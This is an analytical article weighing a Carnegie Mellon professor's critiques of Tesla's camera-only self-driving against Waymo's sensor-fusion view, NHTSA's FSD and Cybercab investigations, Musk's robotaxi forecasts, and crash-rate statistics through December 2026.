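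Rajkumar accepts that cost motivates companies to use only cameras. By Asterisk's figures, a Waymo car in 2019 might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car. The gap has since narrowed. One lidar cost more than $75,000 in 2007, but by 2020 its successors cost around $500, at least in large orders. Industry projections put a full set of sensors at $2,000 to $3,000 per car by 2030.

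Cheap cameras also let Tesla collect far more video than its rivals. By 2019 its customers had driven more than a billion miles in cars with Autopilot, while Waymo's test fleet had driven about 10 million. Tesla's engineers look for situations that the software handles badly, search the fleet's video for similar ones, retrain the network and send the new version to customers' cars.

This is the best answer to Rajkumar's complaint about training. Tesla has taken it further, claiming that its fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so FSD can react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare". That doesn't follow, because a huge fleet will film a once-in-100-million-miles event many times but can't collect examples of something that has never happened. Kilian Weinberger, the Cornell researcher who found Tesla's reasons for dropping radar sensible, told IEEE Spectrum that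 nobody can train for unique cases and that extra data brings diminishing returns.

Rajkumar's argument also goes too far. Human drivers meet things they have never seen, and society still lets them drive. Training that is never complete can still be good enough if the remaining mistakes are rare enough. How rare they are has to be measured from crash data and can't be settled "by definition."

Research on estimating depth from camera images has also helped Tesla. In 2019 Weinberger and his colleagues converted such estimates into the kind of three-dimensional point cloud that lidar produces, which made them much more useful for detecting objects. Karpathy said the following year that Tesla was using this kind of "pseudo-lidar" technique. It narrows the gap with lidar in good light, but it can't recover an object that glare has wiped out of the picture.

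In reply to the comparison with human drivers, Rajkumar said in 2023 that camera technology would not match the abilities of human eyes combined with the human brain "for a long time to come". That forecast about software is now more than three years old. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Cameras and software can evidently do some driving without a person at the wheel, but the launch alone does not show whether they do it safely enough.

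### Waymo's view

Dmitri Dolgov is co-chief executive of Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. He makes a more careful case against relying on cameras. In a talk that CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) transcribed in August, he granted Tesla's main premise, that humans prove driving by eye is possible. He said cameras are therefore reasonable for driver assistance, or for a car meant to drive about as well as a person. But if a company wants to do far better than people, he said, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

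Dolgov also argues that combining the sensors gives a far better picture than any one of them can. "They're not backups to each other," he said, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. In the carpet example, the cameras might record a faint smudge and the lidar a few scattered points. Either signal alone might be too weak to justify braking, but the two together could be enough. The multiplication above treats each sensor as either detecting or missing the obstacle, so it may understate the benefit of combining them.

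Sometimes the sensors do work as backups. In one of Dolgov's own examples, a branch caught in a Waymo car's wipers and blocked a camera, and the car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*.

Dolgov competes with Tesla, and the passage CleanTechnica transcribed includes no data for his curve. He also differs from Rajkumar in allowing that a camera-only car might match human drivers. Rajkumar's point about training would apply even to a car designed only to do that.

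### FSD in glare, fog and dust

The most direct official evidence comes from an investigation NHTSA opened on 17 October 2024, after Tesla reported four FSD crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The worst happened near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Two people had got out of a Toyota on Interstate 17 to direct traffic around an earlier collision. KQED reported that a Tesla Model Y hit the Toyota and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene.

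The agency had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, by the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD failed to detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

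Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona death and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects there were others, because gaps in Tesla's data made such crashes hard to identify. When it upgraded the case, NHTSA extended it to about 3.2 million cars and said it would examine six more recent incidents.

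These crashes support Rajkumar's argument about visibility much more than his argument about training. A vehicle ahead is about the most common object in Tesla's data, but the cameras could not see it clearly. In glare or dust, radar might well have detected it.

But the defect NHTSA alleges is in the software that should recognise when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver, not in the lack of radar. A person dazzled by the sun can slow down, and a camera-only car could do the same if its software recognised the glare. Tesla might therefore fix part of the problem without adding a sensor. In 2025 Tesla said that a new way of processing camera signals had eliminated the glare problem, and NHTSA has asked for the test results.

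In the July 2026 letter, NHTSA demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency said the document appeared relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. Electrek expects the document to show that radar catches hazards cameras miss, but acknowledges that it doesn't know the contents.

The agency also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It asked Tesla to justify Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he posted in reply to a video about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Tesla had until 12 August to respond.

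Nine crashes can't show how much risk Tesla added by giving up radar. NHTSA has not published how many miles FSD drives in conditions such as fog and glare, and human drivers crash in them too. In all nine crashes, a supervising driver also failed to prevent the collision.

### Comparing the sensors fairly

A better test would remove some sensors from a single system and measure what changes. Waymo did something like this while training its models, and found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). This is useful evidence for Rajkumar's view, but Waymo has a stake in the answer, and better visibility does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

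*Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes videos that Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai showed at a conference. In one, lidar detected people about to jump into the road whom the cameras had missed. Such videos show that these cases occur, but not how often.

Waymo (2026) also appeals to its record of more than 200 million miles on real roads. "Cameras are incredible, but they aren't enough," the company writes. But its cars had all three kinds of sensor on those miles, so the record is good evidence that the combination works and little evidence of how Waymo's cars would have done with cameras alone.

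Comparing Waymo's crash record with Tesla's can't settle whether cameras alone are enough, because the companies differ in much more than sensors. Waymo maps its streets in detail beforehand and has driven far more miles without a driver. It also uses separate software to interpret the scene and to plan the route, which makes errors easier to trace, while Tesla trains one network to turn camera images into driving commands. If Tesla's robotaxis crash more often, the cause could be the lack of lidar, immature software or weaker testing.

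Thirumalai himself told Mathews that nobody can compare Waymo statistically with another system, because the companies don't publish comparable safety figures. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

Cruise is a reason not to credit everything to sensors. Its cars also had lidar and radar, but the company never recovered from a serious accident in San Francisco. To measure what lidar and radar contribute, someone would have to run the same car on the same roads with and without them, and properly retrain the software for each version.

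## Musk's robotaxi promises and Tesla's driverless service

At the April 2019 event where he dismissed lidar, Musk forecast that Tesla would have robotaxis on the road in 2020. Rajkumar told the Associated Press that this sounded like "a pipe dream" and predicted that "people will die."

He claimed that Tesla would miss the date, that its technology was not close to ready, and that driverless Teslas would kill people. Some of these claims could be right and others wrong. A company might miss a date by a few months with technology that almost works, or it might start a service on time and then have one of its cars kill somebody.

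No statement by Rajkumar from 2024 to 2026 about Tesla's robotaxis has turned up, so his opinion of the current service is unknown. Reporters covering the 2025 launch quoted a Carnegie Mellon professor, but in Daily Sabah, for example, it was Philip Koopman, not Rajkumar.

### Musk's dates and what happened

In 2019 Musk promised that customers' own cars would earn money by carrying passengers while their owners weren't using them. Tesla had no robotaxis at the end of 2020. Krisher and Veiga (2024) reported in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla's 'Cybercab,' plans to bring autonomous driving tech* that by October 2024 Musk had acknowledged his past predictions were too optimistic.

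That month he unveiled the Cybercab at a Hollywood film studio and gave new dates. He said the Cybercab would be available in 2026, or at least "before 2027", and that Tesla expected to offer unsupervised FSD on the Model 3 and Model Y in Texas and California in 2025. Guests could ride in about 20 Cybercabs, but only around the studio lot. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated vehicles, said Tesla had been claiming for a decade to be a year or two away from real automated driving.

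Tesla put the Cybercab into service in September 2026, within the time Musk had given. Model 3 and Model Y owners in Texas and California did not get unsupervised driving in 2025 and still don't have it.

In January 2025 Musk promised a paid robotaxi service in Austin that June, with nobody in the car (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla paid robotaxi service launching in Austin in June*). Tesla launched in June, but with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. ABC News' *How is Tesla's robotaxi rollout going?* (2025) described a service of 10 to 20 cars that stayed within a small part of the city, avoided bad weather and did not run from midnight to 6 a.m. One car drove on the wrong side of the road for a few seconds, and another appeared to brake for the shadow of a tree. A Tesla investor reported 20 smooth rides over 92 miles.

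Musk said the monitors were there only because Tesla was "paranoid about safety" and predicted they would be gone by the end of 2025, according to The Verge. Kothari (2025) reported in *Tesla Is Finally Letting Robotaxis Drive Solo In Austin* that Tesla was testing cars with nobody on board by mid-December. Tesla began carrying passengers without monitors in the car on 22 January 2026, three weeks later than Musk had predicted, and at first a monitor followed in a second car. The change took months to reach the whole fleet. In August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that all the Austin cars seemed to be running without supervision.

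Musk's predictions have therefore become fairly accurate about small steps, such as the first rides in one city, but are still far off about scale. In April 2025 he predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. The robotaxi fleet had about 1,300 vehicles in December 2026, and no customer's car could yet drive unsupervised.

Musk's latest date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars is 2027. On 3 December 2026 he told shareholders he was 99% confident that it would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, points out that this was a personal forecast, not company guidance. The forecast also assumes that regulators in every country will agree. At the same meeting Musk said, "We have to be careful about the expansion."

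It isn't clear that the 2027 date covers Tesla's older cars. Roughly 4 million have a computer called HW3, and in October Tesla skipped a shareholder question about upgrading them, as Lambert reported. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk said at the December meeting that a hardware bug had left HW3 with one-eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4, instead of the intended third or so. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, limits how large a neural network the car can run while driving. HW3 cars may need a much smaller version of the software or a new computer.

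### The service in December 2026

When the Cybercab entered service on 3 September, Tesla had more than 200 robotaxis running without monitors in six cities in Texas and Florida. Waymo had more than 4,000 in 14 cities, according to The Texas Tribune, which took both figures from a tracking website.

Three months later, the same website put Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles. Kothari cites that total in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* without separating the driverless cars from any that still carry a monitor. Cybercabs were running in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla said they would start in Miami on 10 December.

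Tesla's ride service has grown fastest in places with the loosest rules. In California, it still needs a licensed driver at the wheel. Tesla logged no autonomous test miles there in 2025 and only 562 since 2016, according to CBT News, and it had not taken the steps required to launch a driverless service.

Tesla has driven many of its robotaxi miles with a monitor in the car. It reported 380,000 miles without one by 22 July 2026 and 1 million by 3 September. By the end of September the total was nearly 2 million.

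On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, without saying whether that included monitored rides or testing. If all of them were driverless, Tesla would have driven about 8 million driverless miles in two months, four times as many as in the previous eight months. That is possible for a fleet growing this quickly, but the figure is too unclear to use safely in calculations about driverless cars.

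### The crashes

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The newsletter Motorhead, which is very critical of Tesla, used these reports to count 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026 (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). Nineteen of the crashes happened with a monitor in the car and 24 without. The driverless crashes began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

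These counts make one of Tesla's claims look doubtful. On 22 July its head of AI told investors that the company's 380,000 unsupervised miles had brought "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). But Tesla had six driverless crashes in May and June alone, so the claim can be true only if "notable" excludes crashes that Tesla had to report to the government.

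In *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, Dow (2026) responded to Tesla's claim by citing 17 crashes listed in government documents as of May. Most of those crashes seem to have happened with safety monitors aboard, so they don't contradict a claim about unsupervised miles.

Many of the crashes may have been minor. Motorhead mentions no deaths and three crashes with injuries, two of which happened with a monitor in the car. In September a driverless Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a crash with hospitalization. The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. According to Webtekno's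 *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened during driverless taxi service at no more than about 5 mph, and the two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver.

Five of the 43 crashes happened while a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the employee took over. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. A car that stops safely by itself and waits for a remote driver may still count as Level 4. But these crashes show that Tesla's cars sometimes need a person to drive them, even when nobody is in the front seat.

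The public reports may also be incomplete, because NHTSA is investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report some crashes promptly.

### Four times the human rate?

In February 2026 Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing about four times as often as human drivers. It counted 14 reported crashes and estimated from Tesla's earnings figures that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles, or about one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's safety report, the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

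Nearly all of those miles had a monitor in the car, so the estimate is weak evidence about driverless cars. The monitors may have prevented some crashes, which would make the software look better than it was. But a company must report very small bumps that human drivers often never report, which makes the robotaxis look worse.

The same calculation for driverless cars gives 24 crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. That rate is a little under three times Tesla's figure for human drivers, one every 229,000 miles. With only 24 crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 56,000 miles to one in 130,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is higher than the human one, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap, though the difference in what counts as a crash still might.

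Motorhead treats the August rise in crashes as a sign that the service was getting less safe, but mileage was also rising quickly. Tesla had about 18 driverless crashes in its first million miles, which it reached in early September, and no more than six in nearly a million miles over the rest of that month. This looks like an improvement, although late reports could still add to September's total.

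### What 380,000 miles can prove

Suppose Tesla's July claim were true in the strongest sense, with no crashes of any kind in 380,000 miles. A simple statistical rule then gives an upper limit on the crash rate. If a car crashes at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a crash is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles with no crashes, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/*n*.

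For 380,000 miles, 3/*n* is one crash every 127,000 miles. A crash-free record over that distance would therefore be consistent with a crash rate almost twice the human rate of one every 229,000 miles. An average human driver would have about a one in five chance of covering 380,000 miles without a minor collision.

Such a record would still rule out a very bad system, since a car that crashed every 50,000 miles on average would have less than one chance in a thousand of getting that far. To show that its cars had no more minor collisions than human drivers do, Tesla would need about 690,000 miles without one.

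Deaths are much harder to measure because they are rare. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on the roads, about one per 80 million miles. By the same rule, a robotaxi company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Over 380,000 miles, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 99.5% chance of killing nobody, and a fleet ten times as deadly would still have about a 95% chance.

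Koopman told InsideEVs that what matters in safety is the bad day, which is extremely rare, not the average day.

### The Cybercab investigation

NHTSA is also asking whether Tesla was allowed to put the Cybercab on the road. Federal safety standards set requirements for a vehicle's equipment and crash protection, and many were written for cars with a human driver. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles comply, without needing government approval before sale, and they can ask NHTSA to exempt a design that doesn't comply.

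Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel or pedals, requested an exemption and received it in summer 2026. Tesla instead self-certified the Cybercab. According to Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026), Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, said the investigation probably meant the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla". She thought NHTSA had used the Zoox case to make clear that it expected driverless companies to apply for exemptions.

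NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab. In *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, 苏 (2026) reported for Tencent News that Tesla asked for more time and got 30 days, until 30 October. If the agency decides that the car doesn't comply, Tesla may have to change it or seek an exemption after all. That would seriously disrupt Musk's timetable, but it wouldn't show that the car drives badly. NHTSA is already rewriting the standards to suit vehicles without drivers.

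### Rajkumar's three claims

Rajkumar was right about the date. Tesla carried its first passengers without a monitor in January 2026, more than five years after Musk's deadline. Tesla still hasn't delivered what Musk originally promised, because owners can't send their cars out to earn fares. Musk now expects Tesla to keep "the vast majority" of the Cybercabs.

He was also right that the technology wasn't close in 2019. Tesla took more than six years to launch a driverless service, which operates only in mapped-out areas and sometimes needs remote drivers. But "a pipe dream" usually means something that will never happen, and if he meant that, he was wrong. Tesla now runs robotaxis in several cities without the lidar he thinks they need. Because the cars work only in limited areas, the service isn't a test of his later view that Level 5 may never be possible.

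Tesla's defence is that it delivered, though late. At the 2025 launch Musk praised his engineers for the "culmination of a decade of hard work", and he has presented the slow removal of monitors as caution. This defence has some merit, since a company that misses a deadline because its cars aren't safe enough has done better than one that releases unsafe cars on time. Tesla has also qualified its promises by saying that full autonomy depends on regulators and on reliability "far in excess of human drivers".

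But Musk kept announcing dates before those conditions were met, while customers paid thousands of dollars for FSD. Investors sued over the forecasts in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery", according to *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk*. The dismissal means the forecasts were too vague to support a fraud claim, but it doesn't show that they were reasonable.

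The prediction that people would die is the hardest to judge. Deaths in supervised Teslas, such as those reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), don't settle it, because a human was supposed to be watching the road. Motorhead mentions no deaths in the driverless service up to September 2026. But average human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.025 deaths in 2 million miles, so the absence of reported deaths is almost no evidence that the cars are safe.

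Rajkumar was also reacting to a plan to release driverless cars in 2020. Tesla didn't carry it out, so nobody can know how many people those cars would have killed.

Taken literally, Rajkumar's prediction will almost certainly come true if the service gets big enough. Musk's pay package includes a target of a million robotaxis. If each drove 50,000 miles a year and was as safe as the average human driver, the fleet would be involved in about 600 deaths a year. Showing that Rajkumar was right to think driverless Teslas unusually dangerous would therefore take a death rate clearly higher than that of human drivers, not just a first death. Tesla's driverless cars have not driven nearly far enough for anyone to measure that rate.
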